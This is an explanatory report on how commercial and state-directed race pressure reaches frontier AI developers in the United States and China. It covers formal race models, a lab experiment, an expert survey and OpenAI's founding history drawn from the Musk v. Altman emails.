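# Commercial and state-directed race pressure in AI: how competition reaches developers in democracies and in China

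## What is race pressure, and how does it reach an AI developer?

Race pressure is any incentive to develop or release artificial intelligence (AI) sooner, or with less caution, because a rival might get there first. It falls mainly on frontier labs, the companies and institutes that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nearly all of these labs are American or Chinese. A common view is that the American labs race for commercial reasons, against each other and under scrutiny from investors, while the Chinese labs race because their government wants them to. Whether this view is right matters to anyone who wants to slow the race, because it implies that they should talk to investors and customers in the United States but to officials in China.

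The idea of race pressure is older than the AI industry. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) uses the economists' definition of a technological race, a competition in which the company that finishes first gets the largest reward, and likens AI development to a race for a patent. Speed is worth more to a company with competitors close behind, which gives it reason to spend less on responsible development. Countries can be in the same position. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats military and corporate races separately, while *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) lists firms, laboratories and states together as parties that may gain from being first. Formal race models mostly don't specify whether a player is a company or a country.

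### The developers and the governments

Five companies lead AI development in the United States. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is the AI laboratory of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes Claude and went public in November 2026. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok.

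DeepSeek is the Chinese lab best known abroad, and its R1 model unsettled American stock markets in January 2025. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the Qwen models. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up backed by investors including Alibaba and the internet giant Tencent, makes Kimi. *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models and has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026.

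Among government bodies, the US Defense Department matters mainly as a customer. China's cabinet, the State Council, issues national AI policy, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, drafts the five-year plans and approves large investments.

### Source, channel and behavior

People who talk about "the AI race" tend not to distinguish who the rival is, how the rivalry reaches the people who run a lab, and what those people do in response.

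Race pressure comes from a rival, which may be a firm that could take a lab's customers or a state that could gain power over other states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear of a rival state in its strongest form, the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could dominate the world. AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary.

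A rival affects a lab only when its existence leads to financial consequences, orders or worry for the lab. The route by which this happens is called a channel. In the commercial channel, race pressure reaches a developer through rival firms, investors, customers and the market for staff. Investors matter because many AI companies are start-ups that lose money and use up their funding fast, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out. They have to raise more, which is easier for a company that seems to be winning. Customers can leave within days if they pay by use. Staff can leave too, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that labs attract them with ever-growing pay packages.

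The state channel is race pressure that reaches a developer through government plans, subsidies, purchases, orders or threats. These differ a good deal in force, and an order leaves a company the least choice. A plan shows companies, banks and local officials where money and favor are likely to go, and a company can ignore it, but at some disadvantage. A subsidy makes a training run cheaper, and a contract pays the company that can deliver, which gives its competitors a reason to hurry.

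Race pressure can lead developers to release models earlier, test them less and do bigger training runs. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe the usual path. One company announces a breakthrough, and the others feel they must respond quickly, often by cutting back on planned safety evaluations. Pressure does not always have this effect. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies also compete hard and profit from reaching the market first, yet they rarely skimp on safety trials, because regulators can refuse approval and failures bring lawsuits.

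A developer's behavior also doesn't prove that it is under race pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites safety evaluations published only after the models' release, and OpenAI's disbanding of its team for the control of future superhuman AI, as signs that competition is driving a race to the bottom. Competition may well be the cause, but a short-staffed evaluation team or a disagreement over research priorities would look much the same from outside. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition may affect evaluation, safety margins and launch dates, but rightly requires anyone who claims such an effect to show it in the specific setting. That is difficult when, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems.

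Bigger training runs are easier to observe. In August 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an improved model with the same 753 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as its predecessor. Within days, Zhipu's shares fell almost 17% in one morning. 吕 (2026) explains in *港股“大模型双雄”股价下跌，稀缺性溢价正加速瓦解* that investors had wanted a larger flagship model, although worries about pricing and upcoming results also weighed on the shares.

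### Four combinations

Two sources and two channels give four combinations. The common view covers the two in which the source and channel match.

The simplest form of race pressure is market competition from a rival firm. In November 2026 Anthropic cut the price of its new Fable model by 20%. One day later Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at half price until the end of the month, which made it about a quarter of the price of Anthropic's model. 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] 공모가 밑돈 앤트로픽⋯성장 공식 의심받나*, uses Anthropic's share prospectus to show why such competition hurts the company. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, and 79% of revenue came from customers who pay by use, so a lab in this position cannot rely on last year's model for long.

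In the second matching case, a rival state puts pressure on developers through their home government. The United States limits China's access to advanced AI chips through export controls (government limits on selling chips, equipment or software to other countries). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that when Washington relaxed the controls on one Nvidia chip, the H200, Beijing restricted imports of it to favor China's own chip industry. Beijing also supports the use of AI across the economy through an initiative called "AI Plus", and its latest five-year plan makes robots and other "embodied" AI a target industry. A state in a race may also slow its own developers down. The import limits leave Chinese labs with less compute (the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models) in the short run, for the sake of independence later.

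Competition from China can reach American labs without any action by American officials. On July 17, 2026, Moonshot presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning its trained parameters are published for anyone to run. Bank of America analysts put its price at half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ChinaTechNews' *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell about 1% in early trading as the wider market fell. OpenAI and Anthropic had no share price yet, but ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes the analyst Tony Sycamore, who said the release had reduced estimates of their value by $314 billion. That was a change in opinion, and neither company lost the money. Customers' choices are stronger evidence of competition. The delivery company DoorDash uses Anthropic's models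 for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for lighter ones, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

It is unclear whether the pressure in this case came from a firm or a state. Moonshot is a private company with private backers, but its launch came shortly before President Xi Jinping opened China's annual AI conference in Shanghai. O'Brien thinks the timing was probably no coincidence. That may be right, though any start-up seeking money would also want attention at the country's biggest AI event. American investors reacted to "China" and to a cheap competitor at once, so their reaction doesn't show how much each mattered.

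The direction of the pressure is also uncertain. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reports that K3 revived doubts about the American labs' costly strategy, though analysts still expected demand for compute to grow. An investor who fears a cheap rival may tell a lab to move faster, but may also tell it to spend less, and few people would describe a smaller training run as racing.

In the last combination, by contrast, the pressure comes from a rival firm and reaches the developer through the state. Suppose the Defense Department wants AI systems because it worries about China, and several American labs bid to supply them. The department is competing with China, but each lab is competing with the other American bidders, which might place fewer conditions on how the military may use the product. Pentagon contracts can thus create or intensify a race among firms.

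### Why the political system does not settle the matter

A country's form of government alone does not determine how race pressure reaches its AI developers. A democracy and a party-state (a political system in which one ruling party controls the government, courts and major appointments, as in China) differ in how people come to hold power, but that difference does not settle who owns the labs, who pays for them or who decides what they build.

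The American government intervenes a good deal in AI. In June 2026 it abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns, according to a passing mention in The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program to reach AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues treat that call as part of an American race narrative, the public claim that one's country is in an AI race with a foreign rival and must win it. The call was only a recommendation, but an elected government could run such a program, and democracies have directed computing races before.

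Chinese labs can suffer from each other's success as much as American ones do. On the day Moonshot presented K3, Zhipu's shares fell 28.49% and those of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 15.62%, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). The government did not arrange these falls. By August, according to 吕, Chinese and foreign developers together were releasing new models almost weekly. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which weakens the case that the state is driving its labs toward that goal.

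China's AI labs are still subject to the Communist Party's control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the authorities have told AI leaders in China to avoid travel to the United States. The party lets companies compete now, but it can stop them later. Market competition in China therefore shows that commercial pressure reaches developers there, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the party wanted something else.

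### The two questions, and what would count as evidence

Which channel puts more pressure on developers in democracies? Which is easier to restrain, and by whom? Restraint here means a developer going slower, or taking more care, than its competitive position alone would lead it to.

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. If a lab cuts its price the day after a competitor does, it was probably responding to that competitor. With several rivals, the cause is harder to identify. About two weeks after K3 appeared, OpenAI lowered the price of its small Luna model by 80%, and on August 21 it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by at least 20%. In between, Google released a new model at half its predecessor's price. Anthropic dropped a planned 50% price increase. OpenAI credited better efficiency, and Anthropic said it wanted to give business customers stable costs. Huxiu's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026) reports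 that commentators saw a response both to cheap Chinese models and to competition among the American companies. The dates are consistent with all of these explanations. Timing is also better evidence for prices and launches than for training runs, since a company can decide on a discount overnight but needs months to prepare a large model.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. In China, the state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) for AI, and Huxiu reports that ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, may spend up to $70 billion in 2026. These figures need careful reading, because bank lending is different from a gift and a company's own spending may follow a government's wishes. The figures also leave out government orders. An order to withdraw a model, for example, can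 cost the developer a great deal even though it costs the government almost nothing.

Public statements about race pressure are common, but they are weak evidence of it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) records OpenAI's argument that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in the AGI race with China. The company may believe this, but it would have reason to say so either way. Private statements are better evidence, particularly when they differ from public ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the Axios journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen on their background conversations with senior Biden officials. The officials told them that every move was meant to keep China from getting to AI first, although in public the administration also spoke of ethics, misinformation and lost jobs. This is good evidence about the officials, though less so about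 the labs, and officials who brief reporters still have an audience in mind. The same work also quotes the opposite view, that the AGI race is in practice among mostly American companies.

The strongest evidence would come from cutting off one channel and observing how developers respond. If a lab loses its government contracts and keeps the same release schedule, those contracts probably did not determine its pace. If investors pull back and a lab carries on because the state steps in, the state channel was at least strong enough to replace the commercial one. Government decisions rarely isolate one channel, because a lab that loses a large public customer may also lose its investors' confidence.

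## What do models and experiments say about who applies the pressure?

Mathematical models can isolate one kind of race pressure, which government decisions rarely do. Laboratory experiments can too, but only for very simple races. Models can show which features of a rival should matter, and experiments can show whether people respond to them. Neither can measure the pressure on a real AI developer.

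The two main features of the best-known model of an AI race are lead and enmity, which matter equally. Lead is how far the front-runner is ahead of the next developer in capability, and enmity is how much worse a developer thinks a rival's win would be than its own. People who explain the race by hostility between states are talking about enmity.

### Lead and enmity in the basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in AI & Society in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

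A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the second team stays behind, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, so the second team can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, it has to make up the lead by skimping on precautions, which means choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its own success is worth 1, so a challenge gives it at most s − Δ. It therefore has no reason to challenge as long as

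s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't provoke a challenge. That level is s = Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead and e is how much the follower hates to lose. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. A leader that is far ahead can take precautions, because the follower would have to give up most of its own to catch up. A follower that hates to lose will accept a riskier win, so the leader has to run more risk to stay in front.

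The enmity in this condition is the follower's. The leader's dislike of losing has no effect, since the leader prefers to win in any case. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so the distinction does not affect their results, but it does affect arguments about race narratives. If an American lab is ahead in this model, Chinese hostility to an American win lowers the lab's safety, but persuading Americans that a Chinese win would be terrible does not.

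### A close rival against a feared one

The model has only one level of enmity, so the simplest way to compare a commercial rival with a state rival is to treat them as two separate races, each between two teams. All the numbers in this example are invented.

In one race, a lab leads a commercial competitor by 0.05 and enmity is 0.25, meaning the competitor would rather win but would not consider the leader's success a tragedy. The leader's safety is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The competitor's expected payoff is then 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 if it stays behind and at most 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 if it challenges, so it gains nothing by challenging.

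In the other race, the lab leads a state-backed rival by 0.4, and enmity is 1, meaning the rival gets nothing from the leader's success. The leader's safety is 0.4. At that level, the rival could overtake only by dropping all precautions, and its own AI would then certainly cause a disaster. Although people fear the state rival, the commercial competitor presses the leader harder, since the disaster risk is 80% in the commercial race and 60% in this one. If the two leads were swapped, the state rival would press the leader harder.

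| Rival (invented numbers) | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, close | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 80% |
| State, distant | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Commercial, distant | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |
| State, close | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |

With these levels of enmity, the state rival presses harder than the commercial competitor whenever the lab's lead over the state rival is less than four times its lead over the competitor. In the first two rows, the state rival would only have to halve the lab's lead to exert equal pressure, and any further progress would make it the main source.

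A lab that faces both rivals has to deter both, so it chooses the lower safety level, 0.2. At that level the distant state rival could not win even if it took no precautions, so the lab would change nothing if that rival left the race. If the commercial competitor left instead, safety would rise only to 0.4, because the lab would still have to deter the state rival. Seeing no change after the state rival left would therefore show that it had not been determining the lab's safety level, but would not rule out that it could do so without the commercial competitor in the race.

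The example does not show which row describes the real world. The model measures lead in units of safety, so a lead of 0.4 is the advantage a team would gain by giving up 40% of full precautions. Nobody knows how much speed a real lab gains by skipping a given test, so even a precise estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models in months could not be converted into these units. Enmity is even harder to measure. The useful result is the ratio between enmity and lead, so we can infer little about pressure from evidence of fear alone.

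### More rivals, and what they know about each other

Having more rivals also shrinks the lead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and μ, so the best team's average lead over the second-best is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. This is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. In a crowded market at least one competitor is likely to be close, which is a reason to expect strong pressure from rival firms even if none is especially hostile.

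Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a threshold. Above that threshold, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value, so a firm's participation does not show that it expects a good outcome.

Race models differ on whether knowing more about capabilities makes a race safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger is lowest when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, the paper's formulas give a disaster risk of 50% when neither team knows any capabilities and 67% when all capabilities are public. A team that does not know how close the others are has less reason to cut its precautions to the minimum. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which reviews later work, reports that public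 knowledge of capabilities reduces risk in most races, except where rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. Customers can test a rival firm's released AI models, while a secret government program would leave much more to guesswork, and the two papers' findings do not settle which situation is more dangerous.

A close race need not end in recklessness. In the basic model, *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that are exactly level take no precautions if they have any enmity, but each team chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that repeatedly choose their speed, from a full pause to a full sprint, knowing that a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the firms are level, there are equilibria in which both pause, as long as their capabilities are not too far beyond what is safe. Past that point they race. Pausing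 is possible because each firm can react to the other. A footnote suggests that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If the model fits firms and states equally well, it cannot be used to tell whether commercial or state pressure is stronger.

### Firms inside competing states

Real labs compete with each other inside countries that also compete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures if it thinks other countries are not taking comparable ones. No single recent model puts competing developers inside competing states and lets each level affect the other, though two companion papers by the economist Li Gan come close when read together.

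Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs in one country during a "takeoff period". It begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough risk, and the amount it demands is

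Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects that money is worth more if it comes sooner. κ is the degree to which a head start improves a lab's odds of commercial leadership, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. With Gan's numbers, the total is about 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this, and another 0.50 points arise because each lab ignores most of the risk it imposes on the others. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

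In the model, labs that race get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% risk. The contest's share of this gap in risk depends on the order of the calculation. If the contest is removed first, the risk falls to 12%, which closes about 91% of the gap. If the labs first count the full risk of their own research, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest explains only the remaining fall to 6%, about 39% of the gap.

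Neither figure proves that commercial competition drives the labs. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. Any part of the share that impatience and shared risk cannot explain therefore counts as an effect of the contest. The model has no foreign rival, so fear of China, a founder's ambition or a government's encouragement would all appear as commercial pressure. The 75% risk comes from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate.

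The companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a leading and a following country. Gan points out that a government which had coordinated its own labs would still fear falling behind a foreign rival that kept going. How quickly that fear becomes urgent depends on how the follower makes progress. In the paper's scenario, the follower is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less to copy as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. A lead measured in months can therefore understate how long the leader could pause before the follower catches up.

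Together, the two papers imply that slowing the labs within one country would weaken the commercial channel and gradually strengthen the state channel. In the invented example above, the lab's lead over the state rival would shrink from 0.4 until that rival set the limit. Both papers leave out politics, including lobbying by labs and government subsidies and purchases.

In a framework for AI regulation published by ProMarket, governments and companies influence each other. A government first decides whether to regulate harms from AI, while countries compete over rules. The resulting rules may put national interests above those of business, or companies may capture the regulator and get mostly what they want. The framework does not predict how fast anyone develops AI, but it is a useful correction to models in which states apply pressure and companies only react, since a company may use its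 government to gain an advantage over a competitor.

Role-playing games allow more of this complexity but are less precise. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on games in which people play governments and technology companies. Races could arise purely between companies, especially when states gave them broad autonomy and ignored the risks. Government players tended to put competition with China first, while lab players concentrated on rapid development. The paper's claim that the state interferes more often in private firms in China, and that firms there represent the state's interests, comes from earlier literature rather than from the games. Players who already believe this about China will probably act accordingly, so the games are poor evidence that it is true.

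### How people behave in a small race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested real people instead of modelling calculating players. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and asked each to act for a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of play money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

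From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each. A player who won or tied also risked a setback that wiped out the earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

When the maximum risk was 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe would each have a one-in-ten chance of keeping their 50 units, while two who always chose Safe would be certain to keep them. Participants in this group still chose Unsafe 56% of the time. A player who stays Safe against an Unsafe opponent loses the prize, so choosing Safe is worthwhile only if the other player does too.

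The main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. They expected safer play with a 90% maximum than with 60%, but the share of Unsafe choices was nearly the same. They also expected people's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, and it did not. They later added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time.

The findings relevant to race pressure come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data. The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. In the clearest pattern, participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one.

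The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This relationship was barely significant in one of the two full specifications (p = 0.048, where 0.05 is the usual limit) and not significant in the other, which left out the participant's first move (p = 0.113). After a participant's own Unsafe move, the estimated relationship was reversed. In the preregistered type of regression, neither the opponent's move nor the race position quite reached significance. None of these results establishes a cause, because each move depends on everything both players did before.

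The players were anonymous strangers, so their response to the opponent fits the idea that a close and visible rival creates pressure without hostility. But the experiment did not vary hostility, and no participant was told that the opponent was foreign. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without one. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike a disaster that harms the public.

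The players' situation was very different from that of a company or a ministry. Each player made about nine choices, alone, for a bonus of at most £5. A company's decision to release a model passes through managers, lawyers and a board, who may restrain one another or may all fear the same investors. A ministry does not have to win the race itself and can order a company to move faster or forbid it to compete. No participant had that power. The experiment is evidence that competition can produce risky choices in people who are not especially fond of risk, but it does not show which channel is stronger.

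### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own over several rounds. The experts rated 24 risks from AI. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 for severity on a scale from 1 to 5, virtually tied for the highest rating with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

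On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the estimate fell to about 7%. That was one of the largest falls for any risk, which may mean that the experts consider racing comparatively easy to restrain. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk that starts high has more room to fall, and they left each expert to imagine what the efforts would be.

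These are the opinions of people who work on AI risk, many of whom volunteered, and who rated only the risks they knew well. Such people may worry more than others. A more basic problem is that the survey did not separate commercial pressure from state pressure. It defined competitive dynamics as competition by "AI developers or state-like actors" for strategic or economic advantage, so an expert thinking of a price war between two American companies and one thinking of a contest between Washington and Beijing would have answered under the same heading.

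## How did the race among Western frontier labs begin?

By their own account, OpenAI's founders wanted to make AI safer. Within three years they were looking for billions of dollars to keep up with Google. We know how this happened largely from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, filed in 2024. He accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, of betraying its nonprofit mission. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' private messages from 2015 to 2022. In the early messages, the founders worry much more about a rival's power than about profit.

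The trial settled nothing about motives because the jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Fortune, 2026). On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and threw out the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

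Both sides also chose which documents to show the public. OpenAI (2024) published a set of emails under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses Musk of cherry-picking lines from Brockman's private journal. Some passages are still blacked out. Each side also had a reason to stress the fear of Google. Stressing it made Musk look like a defender of safety, while OpenAI's lawyers, according to The Decoder (2026), argued that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. But Musk's lawyers were also looking for signs of greed in Altman and Brockman, and are unlikely to have held back any from 2015.

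### Distrust of one company

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. By 2014 it was short of money, so it sold itself to Google. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a history of DeepMind, reports that Elon Musk had tried to buy the company too, and that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute. Musk also quarreled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity.

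On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so he thought someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

This argument for joining a race on safety grounds assumes that AI is inevitable, that the new lab would be a better owner of it than Google, and that the lab's arrival would not make Google move faster. The last two assumptions are not obviously true. Anyone who came to distrust OpenAI could use the same argument to start a third lab.

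Hassabis wanted a single team of the best scientists to work in seclusion on safe superintelligence. In *The Infinity Machine*, the history that the LessWrong post reviews, Mallaby (2026) describes his anger when OpenAI appeared. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had attended a DeepMind safety meeting, heard its plans and then, in Mallaby's words, used them "to double-cross him". Mallaby had unusual access to Hassabis, so this is probably close to Hassabis's own version. The two sides also disagreed about the risks. OpenAI's founders feared a single project under someone they didn't trust, and a second lab eased that worry by adding to the competition that Hassabis feared.

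Musk's distrust was partly personal. Brockman testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis and once opened a dinner about AI by asking whether Hassabis was evil, according to a Verge report copied by Digitpatrox. In February 2016, Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, his enmity would be close to the maximum.

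### Bidding for researchers

Commercial competition first reached OpenAI through hiring. On December 11, 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman emailed Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". Altman was passing on hearsay, and the emails do not include the offers themselves. OpenAI's response is better documented. The next day it raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

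OpenAI was competing for researchers with Facebook and Google as well as DeepMind. According to a list that Brockman sent Musk in February 2016, Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founders about $1.25 million a year. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI hoped to hire, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. Musk told Brockman to raise OpenAI's offers, since without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind". Google and Facebook were already competing for researchers with much more money than OpenAI had, so some kind of commercial race would probably have developed without OpenAI.

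The safety mission helped OpenAI compete because it gave people a reason to accept lower pay. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) names Hassabis as the sender of a January 2016 message warning Musk that giving away AI research might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to his colleagues that they should become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was right for now, at least for recruitment. This does not make the founders insincere, but it does mean that their statements about safety are not evidence that they were not competing.

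### From donations to billions

Before OpenAI launched, Musk told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He put in $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why money had become more important. Previously, he said, a large cluster of processors had only let a lab run more experiments at once, so a university lab could keep up with Google. Now researchers could combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) to run one experiment a hundred times bigger than a single machine could handle. A lab therefore needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. In July he asked to expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He estimated that Google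 Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000.

That summer the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, but they fell out over who would control it. On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, but their main warning was about Musk, whose proposed terms would have allowed him to gain absolute control. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. The founders, who had started the lab two years earlier because they distrusted Google, now distrusted each other too. According to OpenAI's March 2024 account, Musk withheld funding during the talks, and Hoffman paid for salaries and operations.

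In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, Musk's car company, described OpenAI's financial problem. DeepMind's operating costs in 2016 were around $250 million, excluding compute, which its parent company could easily afford with about $20 billion in net income. Karpathy thought OpenAI could not compete seriously under its existing funding model, and that publishing its research would only help Google. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". Going for-profit would bring in investment, he wrote, but investors might press too hard in the wrong directions. Musk backed the Tesla plan, but OpenAI's team did not want it, and Musk left the board in February. In December he told the team they needed billions of dollars a year immediately, "or forget it".

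In March 2019, OpenAI announced a new "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and the nonprofit's board would keep control. According to the draft announcement, OpenAI created the company because it had not managed to raise enough as a nonprofit. The draft also said that the company would work only on new technology for now, not commercial products.

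Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's 2026 testimony that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money. That is true only if OpenAI had to keep pace with Google. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever believed that OpenAI could raise hundreds of millions in donations with a determined effort, although Altman was more confident of tens of millions. Even the lower figure would have paid for a good deal of safety research. OpenAI rejected this more modest role in its April 2018 charter, arguing that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough and that it had to be at the cutting edge. It also committed to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It is hard to see which rival would have qualified, given what the founders thought of DeepMind.

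### ChatGPT and the splits around it

The released emails show that by 2022 Altman was thinking about how to keep new competitors out, though they do not explain why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. On October 1 he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model that people could run on their own computers and that was about as capable as GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model. He wanted to do it before Stability, a start-up known for open-weight image models, or anyone else did. He reasoned that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (Willison, 2026). This plan is sometimes confused with ChatGPT, which the email was not about. Someone worried about a crowded race might also want fewer labs, but depriving rivals of funding is an ordinary business tactic.

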